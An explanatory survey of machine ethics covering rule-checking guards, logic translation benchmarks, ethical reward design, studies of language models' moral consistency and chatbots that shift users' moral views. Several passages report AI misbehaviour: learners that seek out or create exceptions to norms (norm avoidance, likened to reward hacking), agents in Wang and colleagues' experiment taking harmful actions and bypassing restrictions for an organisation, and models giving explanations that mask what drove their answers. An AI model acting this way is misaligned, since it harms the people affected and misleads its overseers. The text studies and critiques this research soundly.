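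The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds a duty to report such risks as a third rule and gives it priority over the privacy rule, the only rule that had applied in the case. From then on, the assistant can report a message that reveals such a risk. The advisor can keep correcting the rules this way after seeing what they lead to.

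However, one correction may change too much. The new rule doesn't distinguish serious from minor harm, so if a patient mentions plans to run on a sore knee, reporting that foreseeable harm would also take priority over privacy. The advisor could object again, but only after the disclosure.

The correction also doesn't settle what to do when rules conflict. In the next case, the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about wishes now conflicts with the rule about harm, and nobody has specified which takes priority. The Moral Module therefore permits both reporting and staying silent. This leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the Decision-Making Module, which GRACE was designed to keep separate from moral reasoning.

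The Guard also has the difficult task of matching the agent's concrete actions, such as dialling a number, to the types of action in the rules, such as reporting a risk. In the example, the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. In less predictable situations, it may only be able to estimate whether an action will turn out to be of a permitted type. The researchers have produced two proof-of-concept programs, one for language models and one for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and are building a full version. They have not yet measured how reliably it keeps to its norms or how much it reduces the agent's performance.

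### Language models as translators of norms

All these systems need experts to turn norms into formulas, which is slow work. Language models could do it faster. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena et al., 2026) tested this on tax law, airline baggage rules, housing law and immigration appeals. In one version, the model read the rules and the facts of a case and wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, to compute the answer. In the other, the model answered directly.

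The benchmark has 6,232 tasks, but the main results come from small sets of especially hard ones. The table shows the best score by any of eight general-purpose models. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others use macro-F1, which averages performance on the two possible answers. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50 if both answers are equally common.

| Hard tasks | Number | Best with Prolog | Best direct answer |
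|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 44.4 | 41.2 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8 | 37.8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 46.8 | 32.1 |

Translation into logic helped greatly with baggage fees, where the rules are fixed and the difficulty lies in applying them all. Worked examples also raised the score of OpenAI's o3 model from 18.5% to 90.8%. In immigration appeals, where the decision depends on weighing several factors, the best direct answers were slightly better than the best programs. All these figures are uncertain because the test sets were small. The best score on tax owed, for example, has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so current models may do considerably better.

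The type of error matters more for machine ethics than the scores. Dou and colleagues counted a program's failure to run as an abstention, which at least alerts the user. But many programs ran and gave the wrong answer. A robot that used such a program as its checker would follow the mistranslated norm exactly, and every proof about its behaviour would still be valid.

Farjami and colleagues tested how well language models translate arguments into logic, using 103 short arguments, many about medical ethics. The model translated the premises, an explanation and a conclusion into one of four logics, and Isabelle tried to prove that the conclusion followed. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise its explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with the deontic logic KD, succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). Both models tested did worse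 with ordinary first-order logic, in which someone has to add the link between obligation and permission as an extra premise.

The procedure also checks the premises for contradictions before attempting a proof, which would probably have caught the contradictory assumptions behind Singh's proof that joking is permissible. But an explanation counts as successful only because Isabelle accepts its final version, and a model can reach that point by adding whatever premise was missing. One argument concludes that you ought to give a simple, life-saving treatment to a patient who refuses it while severely confused by a high fever. The explanation is that the refusal isn't autonomous, so it no longer counts against treatment. MedEthEx would also treat this refusal as less than fully autonomous, but would advise the doctor only to try again to persuade the patient. Isabelle can confirm that the stronger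 conclusion follows from its premises, but a doctor would still have to judge whether a confused refusal should count for nothing.

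## Training and prompting AI models to follow an ethical theory

MedEthEx and Arkin's governor apply explicit principles each time they are used. A designer can also use an ethical theory to train a machine, so that it behaves as the theory requires without looking up any principles. The usual method is reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation to earn the most reward over time. The designer builds the theory into the function that sets the rewards. With a large language model, the designer can instead write the theory into the model's instructions, which takes less work.

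### Turning a theory into a reward

The prisoner's dilemma is a convenient example, and it involves machines acting on other machines, which the early prototypes hardly addressed. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting brings more points whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two agents that learn only from their own points can easily end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

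A utilitarian designer could reward the agent with the points of both:

utilitarian reward = own points + other agent's points

A deontological designer would start from a rule instead. One possibility is that an agent must not defect against another that cooperated in the previous round:

deontological reward = −5 for defecting after the other agent cooperated, otherwise 0

In a round that follows cooperation by the other agent, the rewards are:

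| This agent | Other agent | Own points | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | −5 |

Under the utilitarian reward, an agent earns more in the round by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Against an agent that always defects, cooperating produces a total of 5, while defecting produces 2. The reward counts only the total, so it doesn't matter that the defector gets all 5. Jeremy recommended the prank for the same reason.

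The deontological reward makes an agent cooperate with anyone who has just cooperated. After a defection, both actions earn 0, so the reward favours neither and the agent's behaviour depends on accidents of training. The designer could fix this by adding the agent's own points to the reward. Betraying a cooperator then earns 5 − 5 = 0 if the other cooperates again, compared with 3 for cooperating, so the agent still has reason to keep the rule. But if the penalty were only 1, betrayal would earn 4, and the agent would break the rule whenever it expected the other to cooperate. Kant held that a lying promise is wrong however much the liar gains, but under this reward a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. The designer therefore has to set the penalty high enough to offset any gain the agent could ever get from breaking the rule.

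### What researchers have tried

Most published work is less tied to theory than this example. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases and found 605 papers from before January 2024. They kept 62 as relevant according to their introduction, but 48 according to their account of the selection. Research in this area grew steadily from 2020.

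Their tables list 22 papers that changed the reward function and eight that changed the policy. Researchers in the second group typically used inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes an expert and infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. The agent's ethics then come from the expert, much as GenEth's come from its ethicist, but this method doesn't produce a list of clauses that people can read.

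Most of the papers don't state which ethical theory they use, so the reviewers assigned one. They called a paper deontological if it encoded rules or norms and generally called it consequentialist if it didn't, with separate categories for virtue ethics and for values taken from human experts. This gave 12 deontological papers, 11 consequentialist ones, 13 based on experts' values and 4 based on virtue ethics. The consequentialist figure is probably weak evidence that those papers follow a consequentialist theory, since every reinforcement learner maximises something.

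The test problems vary widely. In some, several agents have to share food or water so that the whole community survives. In "vegan" Pac-Man, the agent must win without eating ghosts. In another test, the agent finds rubbish in its path and has to learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. Some examples have little to do with ethics, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. Because teams rarely use the same test, they usually compare their agent with one that has no ethical training, so the published results don't show whether utilitarian or deontological rewards work better. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the developers' own moral judgements.

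### When trained behaviour counts as moral

An agent that spares ghosts because sparing them earns points may not seem to be acting morally. Knoks and Slavkovik set aside what such an agent is really like and ask what would justify calling its behaviour right or wrong. They answer that the designer needs a moral reward function, separate from any reward for the agent's own goals. An action is good, taken by itself, if its moral reward is positive. It is right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward overall. An action can therefore be right without being good. For example, a care robot might receive a small penalty for waking a patient, but waking her is still right if it lets her take a heart drug in time.

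By this standard, the utilitarian and deontological rewards in the prisoner's dilemma both qualify, but the version that adds the agent's own points to the penalty does not, because the agent's gains can then cancel out its wrongs to others.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three published designs. In the first, by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), an agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake three people a cake or to kill them, but it can ask. The agent receives a reward of 1 for baking if baking is right, and 3 for killing if killing is right. Abel and his co-authors observe that the best policy is to ask first and then do whatever the answer requires, and they consider this policy sensible.

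Knoks and Slavkovik like that one function represents the moral truth. They object that the example makes killing three people the morally best action in one of its situations. They also think the chosen policy is moral only incidentally, since the agent selects it for its expected reward. The example has a further problem. If both answers are equally likely and a wrong action earns nothing, asking first earns 2 on average, killing at once earns 1.5 and baking at once earns 0.5. An agent that had nobody to ask would therefore kill. A designer who foresaw this could prevent it with a large penalty for wrongful killing.

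The second design is one of the vegan Pac-Man agents, by Noothigattu and colleagues. The ordinary game awards 10 points for a dot and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. From demonstrations of the desired behaviour, the agent infers a second set of rewards, in which eating a ghost has a weight of −0.97. It learns one policy from each set, and a third component chooses which to follow at each moment. A single setting controls the trade-off between scoring points and sparing ghosts.

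However, the second set also gives small positive weights to eating dots (0.003) and clearing the board (0.55). Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it mixes the aims of the game with the moral penalty, which leaves no principled basis for calling any of the behaviour moral. This seems too strict as a judgement of the agent's behaviour, since anyone can see whether it eats ghosts. It is a better objection to the design, because anyone checking the agent's ethics would first have to separate the moral penalty from the aims of the game, and the two can't be cleanly separated in the weights.

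In the third design, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each value its own reward function and rank the values. The agent maximises the rewards in order of rank, starting with the highest. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to the other two. A single reward function represents all moral reasons as amounts of the same thing, whereas several functions can represent a promise separately from a person's safety.

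But the ranking never changes, which was also the Andersons' complaint about Asimov's laws. If a drowning child's welfare ranks above a promise to meet a friend for dinner, welfare will rank above promises in every other situation too. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also include "achievement", the agent's own objective, among the ethical values. It can never rank first, but it may rank above some of the others, so the agent sometimes learns to put its own task before a moral value.

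### Norms with exceptions, and learners that exploit them

A learner's reward can also come from a system that reasons with explicit norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the story of Pinocchio as a model for this arrangement. The puppet is an agent that will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket is the adviser who tells it what is right.

In the resulting architecture, π-NoCCHIO, the adviser takes account of several stakeholders, who might include the user, the manufacturer and the police. It uses formal argumentation, as the Andersons' eldercare robot does for its explanations, to decide whether a norm applies in a given situation. For example, one argument might be that a taxi must not speed, another that its passenger needs a hospital, and a third that the road is too icy to make an exception. The agent learns from the result as well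 as from its success at the task, whereas GRACE blocks actions that break the norms. Writing every norm and exception by hand would take a long time, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind the advisers' decisions.

While building the system, Alcaraz noticed a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent seeks out or creates situations where a norm doesn't apply. Suppose a taxi may speed only when a passenger is ill. A taxi that earns more by driving fast could learn to look for ill passengers, or to make healthy ones ill, without ever breaking the rule. The deontological agent in the prisoner's dilemma could do something similar, because its rule forbids defecting only against agents that have just cooperated. If it can provoke the other agent into defecting, it is free to defect in return.

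Alcaraz compares norm avoidance to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer never intended, and proposes ways to reduce it. The problem seems especially awkward for a theory like Ross's, because a reward-seeking learner could try to bring about the circumstances that make an exception to a duty. MedEthEx has exceptions too, but it does not act on patients and gets no reward for changing their circumstances.

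### Theories written into the prompt

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently many people expected machines to need either a moral theory written in code or a way of learning values from people's choices. Developers instead trained language models on enormous amounts of text and then on feedback, and the models turned out to reason about ethics fairly well.

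The standard kinds of further training don't impose a single ethical theory. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. In Constitutional AI, another model does much of the rating, guided by written principles. In both methods, the raters may follow no ethical theory or several. Knoks and Slavkovik add that behaviour learned from feedback may not carry over to new environments.

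One way to get an AI model to follow a particular ethical theory is to tell it to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, as part of an experiment on over-eager agents. They wrote 16 workplace scenarios, each giving an agent three legitimate tools and three harmful ones. In one, a patient has very mild knee arthritis, for which guidelines recommend physiotherapy, but the clinic earns more from surgery. Each model went through each scenario 25 times, and a run counted as misaligned if the agent ended it with the harmful action.

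The ten models differed widely, with GPT-5.1 misaligned in 22.4% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 98.2%. However, the prompts strongly encouraged misalignment. In the loyalty scenarios, the standard instructions told the agent to satisfy an organisation's interests unconditionally, even if that meant bypassing restrictions.

Wang and colleagues then added one of three ethical theories to the instructions of a single model, Qwen3-235B, in two runs. The simulated workplace blocked harmful actions in the earlier run, but in the main run it gave strong warnings and allowed them.

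| Theory in the prompt | Misaligned, warnings only | Misaligned, actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Utilitarian | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Deontological | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Virtue ethics | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The utilitarian prompt greatly increased the model's misalignment in one run and greatly reduced it in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighing costs and benefits leads the model to justify breaking rules when the workplace is permissive and obeying them when it is strict. They could be right, but the measurements are unstable. The paper reports results for the condition with no theory and only warnings in three places, with rates of 70.3%, 86.4% and 90.8% for the same model. If the highest figure is the right comparison, the utilitarian prompt raised misalignment by 8 points rather than 28, and the small effect of the deontological prompt in the main run could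 easily be chance.

The prompts are also poor versions of the theories. The utilitarian one asks for the greatest net benefit "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement", which is close to permission to break rules, and it doesn't tell the model to count everyone equally. A utilitarian who gave equal weight to the interests of the patient with the sore knee would be unlikely to send her for an unnecessary operation to increase the clinic's income. The virtues in the third prompt are "loyalty, reliability, and obedience", where Aristotle might have expected courage and justice. Telling an agent to be obedient, after telling it to serve an organisation whatever the consequences, would probably make its behaviour worse. The experiment is good evidence that a sentence or two about ethics can change what an agent does, but it provides little evidence about utilitarianism.

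### Whether a model keeps to one theory

An ethical theory is of little use in a machine that applies it inconsistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether three small models (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) apply theories consistently. They wrote four moral scenarios and three versions of the question for each of three theories. They translated the answers into logic, with help from Gemini and human annotators, and checked whether answers to the same scenario under the same theory conflicted.

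The study's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from one scenario under deontology, in which 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Over the whole experiment, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or 18%. The rate was highest for deontology (9 of 36 pairs), followed by utilitarianism (7) and virtue ethics (3).

Even 18% may be too high. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. In one version of the question, this lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both versions end by asking whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" refers to lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. The prompts also never name a theory, so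 the models had no explicit instruction to answer as deontologists.

Llama's answers to both questions were hedged. The first was that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and the second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and thinking about long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as inconsistent because the first describes a state of affairs and the second an obligation. But both can be true at once, so they don't contradict each other in the ordinary sense, though they may be too vague.

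Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran a more convincing test in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, though they did not design it to compare theories. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone can achieve something good only by breaking a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Then they changed the description without changing the options. One change spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with the agent's own family. They asked about each dilemma 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options so that these details would not decide the result.

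A strict rule-follower should ignore all three changes. A utilitarian should ignore at least the last one, since a hostage's life counts the same no matter whose relative the hostage is. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule under each change, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, so they were not consistently following either theory. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved less than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek moved more.

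People were no more consistent. In a survey of 132 people, putting a family member in danger raised the rate of rule-breaking by 12 points, vivid suffering by about 10 and stated benefits by 8. Ross would not necessarily call favoring family a failing, because he thought that people have special duties to those with whom they have a history. A hospital might still want its software to be stricter than its staff. Sauter and Schirmer raised and lowered a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activations while it ran, without a new prompt or a new reward.

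A model might also cite a theory without acting on it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Other models sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Most adults reason at stage 4, which is about following society's rules, but 86% of the models' answers fell into stages 5 and 6, which are about abstract principles. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference.

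Some models gave reasons that sounded more morally advanced than Kasat and colleagues thought their choices were. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds. I think the evidence for the gap is weaker than the name suggests. Kohlberg's stages describe reasoning, and people at any stage may choose either option in a dilemma, so it is hard to assign a stage to a choice alone. But the worry about models' explanations is also supported by earlier experiments, cited by Kasat and colleagues, in which models wrote fluent reasoning that left out what had determined their answers. The explanations from the Andersons' eldercare robot don't have this problem.

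Training a model directly on moral reasoning may work better than prompting. Kasat and colleagues report that An and Du (2025) used reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning data and found that this can improve a model's performance on cases unlike those it was trained on.

Zhu and Lazar think the pessimistic studies underestimate current models. They looked again at MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models had scored poorly when they wrote free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the same task as the philosophers, listing the points, and had another model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared.

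| Model | Coverage in its own list | Coverage in a free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' lists also contained many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. The comparison is fair, and it makes it hard to deny that models can identify which considerations matter. But Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, scored within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6, so the task probably tests knowledge more than judgement. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a reasoned answer.

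### Chatbots that change their users' ethics

The builders of the advisory systems Jeremy and MedEthEx asked whether the advice would be good, but not how years of following it might affect people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss moral dilemmas with two chatbots they built on GPT-4o, one programmed with utilitarian principles and the other with deontological ones.

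They measured each person's leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. In ten, the harm would do more good than bad, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it would not, so both theories reject it. The standard calculation is:

U = share of harm rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they disagree

D = share rejected when they disagree ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where the theories agree, and in five of the ten where they disagree, has a utilitarian score U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their deontological score D is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. Separate scores are useful because a person can score high on both. For a perfect utilitarian, U is 1 and the formula for D divides by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a handful of such people.

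In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before answering again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores and left their utilitarian scores about the same, and the utilitarian chatbot did the opposite. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

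Lyu and colleagues take this to show that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but all three rounds used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier conclusions. The researchers chose the two-week gap partly to limit this.

The second experiment partly answers that objection because it included questions the chatbots had never discussed. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership, vaccination and the death penalty. A control group had answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. The researchers estimated that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any of them.

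The affected policies include both greater freedom to have an abortion and the death penalty, so they don't belong to one political side. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who worry more about doing wrong themselves become warier of approving anything new, whereas utilitarians can still disagree about a policy's consequences. The estimates cover only the influence that passed through the moral scores, so they don't show that the group as a whole became less favourable. People also rated the policies in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. The chatbots never mentioned the policies, so a company that chose a theory only to make its chatbot behave acceptably could still change how its users vote.

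## What the prototypes are given and how they are tested

When a chatbot discusses a written dilemma, somebody has already chosen the facts, listed the options and named the people affected. Nearly every prototype since Jeremy has had this kind of help, though the form varies. A domestic example shows how much of the moral judgement goes into this preparation.

### A second slice of cake

Walter, who has diabetes, is at his birthday party. He has had two glasses of wine and asks his care robot for a second slice of cake. The robot can bring it, or it can first remind him, in front of his guests, what his doctor said about sugar.

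The user has to give Jeremy ratings of pleasure. Suppose the user thinks Walter would very likely find the cake very pleasurable, and that his daughter is somewhat likely to find it somewhat displeasurable. Bringing the cake scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The reminder would very likely annoy him a little and is somewhat likely to please her a little, so it scores −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, and Jeremy recommends the cake. But a user who considers how Walter will feel at two in the morning might think he is somewhat likely to find the cake somewhat displeasurable. Bringing it would then score −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and Jeremy would recommend the reminder.

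MedEthEx takes duty levels as input. Walter is in effect turning down a diet that his doctor prescribed, so his request resembles the dilemma the program was built for. Suppose the wine has affected his judgement, so going along with him scores only 1 for autonomy. If one more slice would do no harm, the differentials in favour of bringing it are (0, 0, 2), which satisfy clause 2. If it would do some harm, the differentials in favour of reminding him are (2, 0, −2), which satisfy clause 3, and the advice changes to reminding him.

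With the harm value unchanged, a user might reasonably enter 2 for autonomy instead of 1, on the grounds that two glasses of wine don't stop a grown man from deciding about cake. The differentials in favour of bringing the cake then become (−2, 0, 3), clause 1 applies, and the program favours bringing it to Walter. The user therefore has to decide whether the wine matters, which is most of the moral question here, before the program starts.

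This also happens outside invented examples. Nallur, summarising MedEthEx, describes a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic. He treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because the patient may not foresee the consequences, and says the program would advise the nurse to try again. In the MedEthEx team's own training case, the medicine and the danger are the same, but the refusal counts as fully autonomous and the advice is to accept it.

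HERA needs a causal model. Suppose its user gives Walter's embarrassment a negative value and writes that he will give up the cake if he is embarrassed. The embarrassment is then a means of protecting his health, and the program forbids the reminder under the doctrine of double effect. If the user writes instead that he will give up the cake if he is reminded, the embarrassment is a side effect and the reminder can be permissible. Few people could say which is true of Walter. Nallur adds that an agent using HERA cannot revise its causal model in light of new information, so a robot that had watched Walter laugh off such remarks all evening would keep using its original model.

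A Kantian program needs a maxim that includes a purpose. Suppose the robot brings the cake without comment so that Walter will enjoy his party. If every carer did this for that purpose, people would still enjoy their parties, so the maxim passes. Suppose instead that the robot keeps quiet so that Walter will feel well looked after. If every carer did that, patients would learn that they can't infer anything about their health from a carer's silence, and it would stop reassuring them. This maxim fails, provided someone has also told the program what patients would learn. The robot does the same thing in both cases, so the result depends on the purpose, which a programmer has to write.

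With reinforcement learning, the designer supplies rewards. An agent that gains 1 point for granting a request and loses 5 for a dangerous blood-sugar reading will bring the cake if it expects such a reading less than one time in five. If the loss is 20, the limit is one in twenty. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that assigning numbers to outcomes tends to introduce a consequentialist theory, whether or not the designer intends it.

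The systems also differ in when somebody makes these judgements, which probably matters as much as what form they take. A person using Jeremy or MedEthEx can look at Walter before making them, while a designer who fixes the rewards or the causal model makes them in advance for every party.

### The field up to 2020

Suzanne Tolmeijer and four colleagues at the University of Zürich found in their survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, that only 27% of the systems they examined processed their input automatically. For the others, a person had to put at least part of each case into a form the program could read.

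They began with eight databases, whose 706 results yielded 37 suitable items, and then followed up related work until they found nothing new. To qualify, a paper had to describe a system in enough detail for someone to build it, and ethics had to be its main subject. They left out pure theory, theses and whole books. That gave 49 papers, which they classified by ethical theory:

| Type of theory | Entries | Examples |
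|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 | W.D., MedEthEx, GenEth |
| Consequentialist | 9 | Jeremy, the Utilibot, Winfield's consequence engine |
| Particularist | 2 | Guarini's network, Truth-Teller |
| More than one theory | 12 | Arkin's governor, HERA |
| Left to whoever builds the system | 4 | An automated car by Thornton and colleagues |
| Ambiguous | 8 | A deontic logic system by Arkoudas and colleagues |

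There are 50 entries because one paper describes both Jeremy and W.D. Five entries come from the Andersons' team, which suggests the field was small.

The categories are less firm than the counts make them seem. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot follows Asimov's ranked laws, which look like a set of duties, but the survey lists it as consequentialist. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers and could not agree on four of them. When Tolmeijer and colleagues sent their classification to the systems' builders, 18 replied, and 12 of them asked for changes or extra citations, mostly minor ones.

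No system used virtue ethics alone. One combined it with particularism, by training neural networks on human decisions and selecting the best networks through a process modelled on evolution. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that programmers avoided virtue ethics because it is abstract. It is hard to say what character a machine has, and an observer can't tell even from several kind acts whether they come from a virtue, because that depends on the reasons for them.

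The survey found that over half the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples. It lists W.D., Jeremy and the Utilibot among those with none. Authors rarely published their code, so other researchers could not easily test the systems themselves. Fewer than 17% of the systems let users give feedback on the answers.

### What changed afterwards

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that relies more on data. Its best-known example is Delphi, a 2021 language model trained on a very large collection of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Anyone could type in a question and get a verdict. Delphi usually agreed with human judgements, but people soon found they could change its answer by rewording the question. Critics also objected to using what people think as a guide to what anyone should do.

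Virtue ethics is still rare but no longer absent. Zhong and colleagues list seven papers that draw on it, including one on a reinforcement learner that plays a virtuous character in role-playing games. Part of the change comes from how papers are classified, since one of the seven is on the automated car by Thornton and colleagues, which the Zürich survey had already included under another heading.

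Testing has improved mainly where data are available. Most of the systems that learn from examples came with an evaluation, while nearly half of the papers on top-down systems had none. This is partly because a team with 10,000 human judgements can train on 9,000 and test on the rest, but a team that has programmed Kant's universal-law test has no such set of answers to check its system against. The figures don't show whether top-down work got better or worse after 2020, because Zhong and colleagues chose a representative set of papers instead of trying to find them all. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) is a more recent survey of implementations.

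Researchers have also built shared tests. The ETHICS dataset contains short everyday scenarios on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, and its creators kept only those with a clear answer. In a simulator called Ethical Smart Grid, agents consume and distribute energy in a neighbourhood, so researchers can see whether comfort is shared fairly. Zhong and colleagues report that few machine ethics teams use such resources yet, and that the field has no common standard.

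### What each kind of test can show

A worked example shows that a program can produce a sensible answer at least once. The program's author usually picks the example, often after building the program, so it is weak evidence of how the program handles other cases. The example can still be useful because readers may notice that the answer is wrong.

A proof or a model check covers every case within its assumptions. Zhong and colleagues describe an example that the Zürich survey also counts. Louise Dennis's team rebuilt the consequence engine from Winfield's hole experiment and proved that it selects an action it predicts will end with the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This is a strong guarantee about each choice, but it concerns predicted outcomes and treats choices one at a time, so it wouldn't rule out the hesitation in Winfield's third trial.

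Model checking can also be slow. Nallur reports that checking four properties of the unmanned aircraft took four days, and concludes that a checker could not keep up with an aircraft whose situation and permitted policies change in flight. The checks on the approaching-aircraft scenario were far quicker, so the time presumably depends on how much of the system and its surroundings the model includes.

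The remaining tests compare a system's answers with people's opinions or with a text. Ordinary people are the easiest to ask, and if a care robot's conduct appals most of them, its builders should want to know. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that moral opinions differ between cultures, and that a large majority can be wrong, as when much of the world accepted slavery. The law is more definite, but it doesn't cover most of daily life, and a robot that lied to Walter about how much cake was left would probably not break any law.

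Experts in ethics have thought harder about the questions, but they often disagree, as some did over GenEth's answers. Comparing a machine with experts works best when the experts already do the job it is meant to help with, and one of the older systems was tested this way.

### SIROCCO and the engineering board

Bruce McLaren's two advisory programs reason from cases. Truth-Teller compares two situations in which someone has to decide whether to tell the truth. It lists reasons that apply to both, apply more strongly to one, or apply to only one. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a patient bad news the day before the patient's daughter gets married, and a woman must decide whether to tell a friend that his new haircut doesn't suit him. In a good comparison, the program would note that honesty could cause distress in both cases, and that only the patient needs the truth to decide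 about treatment.

SIROCCO, short for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes, handles ethics cases in engineering. Suppose an engineer discovers that a client's building is unsafe, and the client tells her to keep it confidential. Someone first describes the case in the program's formal notation. SIROCCO then searches a store of past cases, each linked to the principles used to resolve it, and returns the cases and principles that seem relevant. The principles here might include the duty to protect the public and the duty to keep a client's confidence, but SIROCCO doesn't determine which should prevail.

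The evaluation compared SIROCCO's results with those of an engineering ethics board given the same task. The program succeeded in finding relevant cases but performed worse than the board.

This is better evidence than most prototypes have. The board does the work professionally, engineers need help with the task, and the program could fail and partly did. The builder can also see from the result what to improve. A test in which the author decides whether the output looks reasonable has none of these advantages.

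The test measures whether SIROCCO finds the relevant material. A program could match the board's list perfectly and still, if asked for a verdict, put the client's confidentiality above the tenants' safety. The board's list is also an imperfect standard. A board may leave out a relevant case because it already has enough to support its decision, and a program that finds that case would lose marks.

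The board and the program also started with different information. Whoever translated the engineer's story into formal notation had already decided which details to keep. If that person left out the tenants, SIROCCO could not have found out about them, whereas a board member could have asked who lived in the building.

### Dilemmas as the main test

Few teams have a board to compare their system with. Nallur found that simulated dilemmas are the most common way to evaluate ethical machines, and that four recur: the runaway trolley, the choice between baking a cake and killing someone, the burning room and the lying dilemma.

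In the burning room dilemma, a robot can try to rescue an object that its owner values, but may be destroyed in the attempt. It has no information about how much the owner values the object compared with the robot, and asking the owner takes time. In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot finds that it can get a patient to exercise by lying and making the patient feel guilty. The question is when, if ever, it may do so.

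Engineers like such tests because anyone can run them on any kind of system, whatever theory it follows. The tests also expose differences between theories, as the two trolley cases do. Nallur acknowledges that they cover few domains and may reflect the biases of the technologists who choose them. More dilemmas would help widen the coverage. He finds it harder to answer the objection that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test. Still, he expects engineers to keep using them until somebody proposes another objective method.

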